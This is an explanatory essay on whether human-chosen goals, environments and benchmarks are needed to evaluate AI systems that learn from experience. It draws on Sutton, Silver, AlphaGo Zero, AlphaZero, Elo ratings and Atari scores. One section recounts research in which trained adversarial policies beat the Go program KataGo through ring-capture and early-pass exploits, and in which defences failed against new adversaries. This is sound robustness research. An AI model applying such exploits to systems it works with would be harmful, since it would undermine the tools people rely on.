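# Whether human benchmarks and human-defined goals remain necessary for evaluating AI systems that learn from their own experience

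## The claim that AI is always judged by human standards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. Most AI systems in everyday use instead learned first from text, pictures and code that people had made. An agent that learns by acting needs less of that material because it generates its own data. Some researchers hold that this frees it from the limits of human knowledge. Others answer that people still decide what the agent is for, build the world it acts in and judge how well it did, so human standards govern the outcome whatever the agent learned from. The dispute is about how to decide whether such a system has succeeded, and what people need to contribute to that decision.

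### Learning from experience and learning from examples

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to find its way back to its charging dock. The flat is its environment, which it acts on and observes. At each moment it receives an observation, such as which room it is in and how much charge remains, and chooses an action, such as driving through a door. Its reward, the number its designers built it to increase over time, might be 1 when it docks and 0 at every other moment. Its experience is the data it generates by acting and observing what follows.

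Two things inside the machine change as it learns. One is the policy, its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The other is the value function, a prediction of the reward still to come from where it stands now. Since docking pays 1 and nothing else pays anything, the value of a room is simply the estimated chance of reaching the dock from there. Say the estimate is 0.4 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the hallway, and the machine drives from the first into the second. It has earned no reward yet, but its prediction has gone up by 0.5. That rise makes the policy more likely to choose the same door next time. It also suggests that 0.4 was too low for the bedroom, and a method called temporal-difference learning corrects the figure:

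V(bedroom) ← V(bedroom) + α × [r + V(hallway) − V(bedroom)]

V is the value, r is the reward received on the way (0 here), and α is the step size, which sets how much each prediction error changes the estimate. With α at 0.1, the bedroom's value rises from 0.4 to 0.45. The general formula also discounts later rewards.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, used chess to explain the same mechanism in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). Taking an opponent's piece does not win the game, but it raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. He gave the same account of a founder who works for ten years towards selling a company. Besides the policy and the value function, Sutton's agent has perception, which works out the current situation from raw observations, and a transition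 model, which holds its beliefs about what each action leads to. Reward is only a small part of what the agent learns this model from. It learns mostly by seeing what happens, such as whether the door it drives through opens onto the hallway as it predicted.

Learning from human examples lacks this loop. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, first learns from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup* (Kahn, 2026) describes a later phase in which human evaluators often rate the model's outputs, sometimes with just a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A vacuum cleaner that learned only from examples would copy recordings of its owner steering it by remote control. It might drive very well, but if someone then moved the dock, nothing in the recordings would correct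 it.

Sutton told Patel that the difference is one of goals. The language model learns "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", and nothing in that defines the right thing to do. Patel objected that predicting the next word is a goal, but Sutton replied that it is not a substantive one, because predicting the words does not influence them. Patel also pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, though he thought learning about the physical world was a very different matter. The distinction is therefore between two ways of learning, which a single product can combine.

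David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at the AI company Google DeepMind, illustrated learning from experience at a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025 with a film of a baby picking up toys, handling them and putting them down again, as Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Silver calls the present period the "era of human data" and wants an "era of experience" to follow it. A game that Kahn recounts shows why he distrusts human data. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that every expert commentator took for a mistake but that proved a key to winning. Human evaluators rating the program move by move might have marked that move down and so trained the program not to play it, whereas the result of the game counted in the move's favour. But people wrote the rules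 that decide who wins at Go, and the opposing view starts from that fact.

### The argument and its two readings

In steps, the opposing view runs as follows.

1. People choose the reward, build the environment, supply the check and read the result.
2. Evaluation needs a standard, something that makes one outcome better than another.
3. So every evaluation of a system that learns from experience rests on human standards.

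Even Sutton accepts the second premise. He told Patel that without a goal there is "no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". The first premise fairly describes ordinary practice. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (2026) explains reinforcement learning as trial and error in pursuit of a reward "that the person training the model establishes".

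The conclusion could mean that people chose the criterion by which someone judges the system or, more strongly, that no other standard is possible. The premises support only the weaker claim, because they describe what people do for the systems they build, which does not show that nobody and nothing else could have done it. The stronger claim needs another premise, for instance that a standard exists only where some person has adopted one.

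Sutton's own examples make that extra premise doubtful. When Patel asked what a general learning agent's reward would be, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is to avoid pain and acquire pleasure. No person assigned the squirrel its reward, and a squirrel that finds no food in winter has failed at something even if no biologist ever observes it. A defender of the strong reading can reply that "failed" is the biologist's word. On this view, evolution produced an animal that looks for nuts, and that fact becomes a standard only when an observer has a view about what squirrels are for. The two sides therefore disagree about what a standard is, a question that building more capable AI would not resolve.

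The weak reading, by contrast, may be only trivially true. If a standard counts as human because a person reads the result, then every evaluation that a person carries out qualifies. Someone who weighs a stone in kilograms uses a human convention but does not choose how heavy the stone is. To say anything informative about a learning system, one has to ask which parts people supplied and what would have happened without each of them.

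### Five human roles and four senses of "necessary"

People can supply five things to a learning system: the examples, the goal, the environment, the check on results, and the reference for comparison.

| Role | Robot vacuum cleaner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Recordings of the owner steering it home | Games between strong players |
| Goal | Reaching the dock | Winning |
| Environment | The flat and its furniture | The board and the legal moves |
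| Check on results | An electrical contact in the dock | A routine that detects checkmate |
| Reference for comparison | The time the owner takes to steer it home | The rating of a human champion |

A system can do without some of these roles and still depend on the others. The vacuum cleaner that learned by trial and error had no examples or reference, yet people decided that it should dock, arranged the furniture and wired the contact. They also wrote its learning program, but that falls outside the five roles because it affects how well the machine learns, not how people should judge the result.

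Discussions of AI often confuse human references with human-chosen criteria. A human reference is a level of performance measured in people and used as a comparison for a machine. A human-chosen criterion is a rule, picked by people, for what counts as success, whether or not anyone compares the machine with a person. Winning at chess is a human-chosen criterion, since people invented checkmate, but it is not a human reference, because two programs can play each other and one can win without any comparison to a person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing itself. "Stronger than the world champion" does use a human reference, and it also depends on the criterion, because a champion's rating summarises wins, draws and losses. Since the criterion does not need the reference, a program that outplays every living person makes the human reference uninformative without changing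 what counts as a win.

The word "necessary" is also ambiguous. A human contribution may be needed to start the process (origin), to keep it running (operation), for evaluation to be possible at all (principle), or for people to decide whether to rely on the system (use). The vacuum cleaner needed a human goal at its origin, because somebody had to decide that it should return to its dock. It does not need a person to confirm each docking during operation. The question of principle is whether docking could count as success in a world without people, and the squirrel is a clearer example of that question than the vacuum cleaner. An owner whose flat has an open staircase will want to know more about the machine than how often it docks before relying on it, which is a question of use.

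An example from particle physics shows that deciding whether to use a system can require human judgment even when rating its performance does not. On a panel that Harris describes, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad explained that a person controls, in real time, the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider. A reinforcement learning agent could in principle learn the job from its own successes and failures, but a failure would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Nobody would need to rate the agent's performance then, because the damage would be obvious. People would still have to decide beforehand how much damage to accept while the agent learned. Silver, on the same panel, agreed that the method belongs in areas where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them.

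### Who does the checking

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposed the verification principle, which holds that an AI system can build up knowledge, and keep it correct, only as far as it can check that knowledge without help. Sutton argued that if the system cannot tell whether it is working, people have to find and repair its errors, so it can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. His slogan for this was "Never program anything bigger than your head".

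The essay describes several levels at which a program may or may not check itself. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, verified its choice of moves by searching through the positions they led to. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it relied on a formula for scoring positions that people had tuned by hand and that it never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring formula, which Sutton counted as a major strength. The next level is knowledge of what actions lead to. In chess a programmer can enter the consequences of every legal move, but nobody can enter in advance whether Leslie will be in her office when someone arrives with a bagel. Large hand-built databases of common-sense facts, such as CYC, were the least able to check themselves. They contained statements like "Birds have wings" but could not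 check whether a bird has wings.

Sutton's principle concerns how a program checks what it has learned, not how its goal is chosen. TD-Gammon could correct its scoring function because every game of backgammon ends with a winner, and people had defined winning long before there were computers. A program can therefore fully satisfy the principle and still pursue a goal that people chose. In the terms above, self-verification removes people from operation, but it doesn't show whether they were needed at the origin.

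Sutton broadened the criticism in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay argues that the biggest leaps in AI came from machines with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge, while researchers kept trying to force their own intuitions into the algorithms. Sutton has since said that he never thought prior knowledge and learning had to conflict. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called them natural friends that "in practice" have been enemies, because people who are fond of existing knowledge end up wanting it to win.

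The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the 2019 essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still contributing, but at a different point in the process. Image-labelling networks, one of the most celebrated successes of the time, worked because people had designed their front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. The same networks lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a red thing as red in changing light, and one of them mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that if a bigger training set is used to fix this, people have to assemble it and put what they want the system to learn into the labels, which is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming colour constancy directly. He made the same complaint about the choice of network architecture and training regime, and called the claim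 that AI succeeds without people "sleight of hand".

Brooks was writing about systems that learned from labelled pictures, and his point about labels does not apply to an agent that has none. His general point still applies, because someone has to write the agent's reward and build or choose its environment. Patel drew a similar admission from Sutton, who said that when today's networks carry over well from one situation to another, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did: "Humans did it. The researchers did it." But Brooks is counting the ingenuity and cost that go into building a system. A bridge also takes a great deal of human ingenuity, yet whether it holds under a lorry does not depend on the engineers' judgment. Brooks's reply is good evidence that people have been needed to create AI systems, but it gives no reason to think that only people could supply a standard for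 them.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, starts from much the same observation as Brooks, that learning systems still depend on human work, but he wants the machine to take over that work, whereas Brooks wanted it counted when methods are compared. Many companies now train models on synthetic data, which programs generate for the purpose. Javed told Sequoia Capital that people still decide which synthetic data is good, and that if the engineers at the big laboratories all went on vacation, nobody would be there to generate it. One of the hosts countered with self-driving cars, which several companies train mainly in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators, compared them with real roads and fixed them wherever they were wrong, and he asked why the agent could not do that itself. An agent that learns its own model of the road can correct the model whenever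 a prediction fails, while a simulator that people made stays wrong until a person notices.

In his most recent account, Sutton divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep the ones that work. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued in June 2026 that ordinary generative AI produces plenty of variants but cannot identify which of the new ones are good. Without evaluation, he said, a novelty "flickers away and is lost".

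Sutton accepts a person as the evaluator, so a user who picks the best of several generated images completes the process. A clear goal can also complete it, and The Decoder lists four: a checkmate, a formally valid proof, a successful run of a program, and a high reward in a simulated environment. For these goals, the user can be replaced by a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether an output is correct without asking a person each time. This is why Sutton's criticism does not apply to a good deal of current AI. He named AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery. Yet people chose the criteria for all four goals. They made the rules of chess, wrote down what a formal proof must satisfy, specified what the program should do and set the reward in the simulator. A verifier therefore replaces many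 separate human judgments with one made in advance. How far this can go beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks is an open question, according to the same article.

### The attempts to take people out

Two new companies are betting that it can go very far. In 2025, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* forecast that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience. Some months later, in January 2026, Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April. Its law firm, Cooley, describes its mission in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) as creating a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience". Silver had stated the motive more plainly on a DeepMind podcast that Kahn quotes: "We want to go beyond what humans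 know". On that description, the company would abolish the first of the five human roles, providing examples, and also the human evaluator who marks down whatever looks odd. By September Silver had six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues, and Kahn reports that the company remains committed to reinforcement learning.

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on 13 July 2026, on leaving programmer John Carmack's AI company, Keen Technologies. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need "fundamentally new ideas". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the lab promises on its website algorithms that learn while they run, without storing or replaying data. Its long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters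 (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The founders base this approach on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that nobody can teach a machine everything beforehand.

Oak Lab's founders want to relieve people of more work than Silver's stated aim would. They want the agent to take over the simulator and the upkeep of its own knowledge, as well as the examples. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's knowledge is correct because people made sure of it during training and then froze it, whereas he wants a mind that keeps itself coherent. This makes the verification principle a company's research programme. Javed's favourite illustration is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He argued that teaching it with synthetic data would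 first require hiring experts to work out what the right data is, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. But he also said of the drone, "That's what I want", and then, "If that's my goal". In his account, a person still sets the goal, even though nobody has to supply examples, a simulator or expertise.

Sutton's plan for the agent's own goals is more ambitious. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, describes an agent that continually constructs new features of its situation and sets itself a subtask based on each. According to Hu (2026), in the Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said in Shanghai on 19 July 2026 that defining subproblems should be left entirely to the agent. A vacuum cleaner built this way might set itself tasks no one had thought of, such as reaching the hallway or learning to open a door that stands ajar, but it would still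 get its reward at the dock. Sutton's agent also develops from actions, observations and reward, and it solves subproblems to get more reward. He told the audience that the design cannot yet be carried out, and that artificial general intelligence may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

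## Learning Go and chess without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Go is a good test of that claim because people gave the program only a few things, and its makers listed them.

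### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program with two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network therefore serves as both the policy and the value function. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

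The search improves on them. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play through positions that earlier simulations have already reached. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising to the network but that the search has seldom tried:

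U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into Q for every move in the line. The search gradually makes most of its visits to good moves, and the shares of visits form a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the move receives 40% of the visits because the network rates the positions after it highly. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 5% towards 40%.

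The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and a routine scores the final board. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The network's parameters, θ, change so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second gets smaller as p approaches π. The third, weighted by a small constant c, keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which then supply better targets. This is self-play, in which a system trains against a copy or earlier version of itself. A new version of the network took over generating games only if it beat the best previous version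 in more than 55% of 400 games, so no person had to choose between versions.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used much the same algorithm but had started from human games and had hand-designed inputs. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

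Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games that people had played on an internet server. It correctly predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Ranking the two by their agreement with experts would therefore have put the weaker player first. AlphaGo Zero did find many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but it came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned ladders late, although these long chains of captures are among the first things human beginners learn.

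### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero followed within months and applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) made surprisingly few changes. AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of winning, but AlphaZero predicts the expected outcome, with a draw counting as 0, because chess games often end in draws. AlphaZero also keeps updating a single network, without AlphaGo Zero's 400-game trials. The team used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They trained a separate copy for each game.

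| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent in the 100-game match | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times were short largely because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games at once. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose methods of scoring a position relied heavily on human expertise. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

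The Go match also shows that AlphaZero could learn Go without one piece of human knowledge used in AlphaGo Zero. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction, so Silver and colleagues left this technique out of AlphaZero altogether. AlphaZero still won the Go match 60–40, but it had trained on about four times as many games as its opponent, so using the symmetries may well have reduced the training needed.

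### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. They say someone would have to replace this knowledge to make the program learn a different game.

- **Rules.** The program knows which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
- **Scoring.** Training used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a rule set written for computers, because the scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the borders are settled. The matches used Chinese rules.
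- **Board structure.** The network receives the position as a 19 × 19 image.
- **Symmetries.** The program treats rotated and reflected positions as equivalent, and views the board from the side of the player to move.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's description of this way of learning as *tabula rasa*, or "blank slate". He treats what any mind or machine can do as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three, but AlphaGo Zero had a good deal. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search themselves rather than having the system learn it. They also chose convolutional layers, a network design that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears on the board, and used their own judgment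 about each game when they decided to use Go's symmetries and then drop them for chess.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search, only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra built-in structure, which he saw as an example of "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

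One reply to Marcus is that the rules define the task but don't include knowledge of how to play it well. Someone who has just read the rules of Go knows everything on the first two lines of DeepMind's list and will still lose to any club player. AlphaGo Zero started with the same information and at first played at random. This reply covers the rules and the scoring, but Marcus is right that the slate was not blank when it comes to tree search and convolution. Neither is part of the rules, and researchers had developed both over decades, partly by working on Go.

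But tree search and convolution, like the vacuum cleaner's learning program, affect how well the machine learns, not how anyone judges the result. The rules and scoring set that standard, though a program can learn to play without being given the rules. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned for itself what its moves lead to. Its training games still needed something to reject illegal moves and declare the winner, because otherwise it would not have been learning Go.

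Marcus mentions in passing that the system might need retraining from scratch to play a version of Go in which the aim is to lose. The same algorithm could do this. If the programmers reversed the sign of z, the game's outcome, millions of games of self-play would produce a system that is very good at losing. AlphaGo Zero generated its own experience, but people had already chosen winning as the aim.

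### What an Elo rating measures

The comparisons between these programs use Elo ratings, the system by which chess players are ranked. It gives each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, but they state that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, which is consistent with using 10.

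AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master had 4,858. These ratings give AlphaGo Zero a predicted chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%. It won 89 games in their 100-game match. Chance alone would typically move such a result by three or four games, so the prediction was about as accurate as could be expected. The prediction held even though the ratings came from games played at five seconds a move and the match allowed each side two hours.

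This calculation involves no human players. It depends only on the difference between the two programs' ratings, so subtracting 5,000 from both, which leaves AlphaGo Zero on 185 and Master on −142, gives the same 87% prediction. Games between programs can therefore establish their order and the gaps between them, but not where Lee Sedol would rank among them.

Silver and colleagues tied the rating scale to human play. They fixed the ratings of four programs at values from earlier work: three older programs and the version of AlphaGo that had played the European champion Fan Hui. They also added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without these results, they explain, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This is probably because a new version can learn to beat its predecessor almost every time without improving nearly as much against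 unfamiliar opponents. Games against people were needed to place people on the scale. They also widened a narrow pool of opponents, though unrelated programs might have done that too.

In some chess positions, a program's moves can be checked against perfect play rather than against people or rival programs. For positions with up to six pieces, and some with seven, programs have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the best move in a table, so a player's choice is either right or wrong. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) discusses how to compare AlphaZero with known cases of perfect play. The full games of chess and Go are far too large for such a table.

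AlphaGo Zero also did not play any people in these tests. It beat programs that had beaten people, so calling it superhuman assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. A rating system that gives each player a single number makes the same assumption. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it turned out that it can fail in Go too.

### Weaknesses that self-play missed

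Exploitability measures a player's worst case. It is how much more an opponent gains by playing the best replies to the player's strategy than they would if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is completely exploitable, while one who chooses at random is not exploitable at all. Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability, but any opponent that reliably beats the program gives a lower bound. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

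Wang and colleagues' adversaries trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo instead of themselves. They learned only from their own moves, and their search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by leaving a few stones inside KataGo's territory and getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, the territory around those stones did not count for KataGo. Two human players would normally agree that the stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the win. Whether this was a real weakness therefore depends on which human scoring rule applies. Wang and colleagues blocked the strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

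They repeated the attack against this patched KataGo, and the second adversary found a way to win that would count under any scoring rule. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Against the ordinary KataGo, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search. It won 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

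The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. No set of Elo ratings can represent the cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

People could use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

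In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

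| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

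The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other attacks were variations on the ring. The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the adversary that had won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions a move. But as of June 2024, none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained adversary. The new network design had no convolutional layers, so its defeat ruled those out as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, since a program that only plays opponents with its own habits is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggested training against far more varied attacks, or against whole populations of different players.

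A program found these weaknesses, and the rules of Go were enough to establish that it had beaten KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 as a sparring partner and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses. KataGo's training lacked an opponent from outside its self-play loop, and such an opponent does not have to be human. Once people knew what to look for, online players helped by finding new kinds of ring, which the developers added to the training.

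An outside opponent also stops being an independent test once the defender trains against it. In the nine-round experiment, the defender trained against each adversary and learned to beat it, but the next adversary won again. Passing a fixed set of tests, whether written by people or programs, is therefore weak evidence of safety against untried tests.

Human play does serve as a reference in one definition of robustness. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would not commit. They also define robustness without reference to people, as the amount of computing power needed to train an adversary that beats the program. The second definition is enough for comparing programs, but the first matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on one, because it shows whether the program fails in ways a person would have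 avoided.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Reliance also depends on whether people can understand what a self-taught program has learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined AlphaZero's network and found many close matches to human chess concepts. These had developed during training, although the program had never seen a human game.

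In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people do not already know. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that go with a plan over several moves, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and only if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated each concept.

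Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. In the first phase they solved puzzles without help. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play. In the third they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
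|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The samples are small, though, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, and every player was taught, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. The result is encouraging but limited evidence that strong players can pick up some of these ideas.

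In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it further up the board to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then brought it back to that square. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, and in one line of play that makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the move "clever". This player had not found AlphaZero's plan in any puzzle before being taught the concept, but found it in two of four new puzzles afterwards. Another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, was not learned. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching and missed it in another afterwards.

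In this experiment, the researchers counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. Several players mentioned that move in their notes but played another, so their answers counted as wrong. This reverses the usual comparison by judging some of the world's best players against the machine. The rules of chess still decide whether a move wins, so AlphaZero's choice is not the final authority.

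People can learn from a program's good moves without discovering its bad ones. Go professionals had studied KataGo's play for years before anyone showed them its weakness in handling ring-shaped groups of stones.

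## Game scores measured against human players

Two Go programs can play each other, and Elo ratings turn the results into a ranking. In most games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, the player has no such opponent and collects points until the game ends. A score of 400 means little to anyone who does not know the game. In 2015 DeepMind made these scores easier to interpret by comparing them with those of a person who played the same games. Many later claims of "superhuman" play are based on this comparison.

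### One tester with two hours of practice

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, is the Atari system that Marcus compared with AlphaGo Zero. It learned 49 games by trial and error, with a separate network for each. It received only the screen, the score, the number of lives left and the number of possible joystick actions, with no information about what each action did. It trained on each game for about 38 days of playing time, without using any games played by humans.

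The companies that made the games had designed the levels and decided what earned points, so people still supplied the environment, the goal and the check on results. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) count this as an advantage in *Agent57*, because no researcher could have shaped the games to suit an algorithm.

The human reference was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. DeepMind used the average score. The tester played with the sound off and could not pause, save or reload. The human-normalised score then places the agent on a scale from random play to the tester:

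human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Subtracting the random score matters because pressing buttons at random earns points in many games. An agent that scores no better than random play gets 0%, and one that matches the tester gets 100%.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN scored 401.2 and the tester 31.8, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put random play at 1.5. On these figures DQN played at about 13 times the human level:

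(401.2 − 1.5) / (31.8 − 1.5) = 399.7 / 30.3 ≈ 1,319%

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed replacing the tester with the human world record, which for Breakout is 864:

(401.2 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5) = 399.7 / 862.5 ≈ 46%

The same play is now less than half as good as the human reference. The record is not an entirely fair comparison either, because people set Atari records over several hours, while DQN had five minutes a game. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let their own agents play for up to 100 hours.

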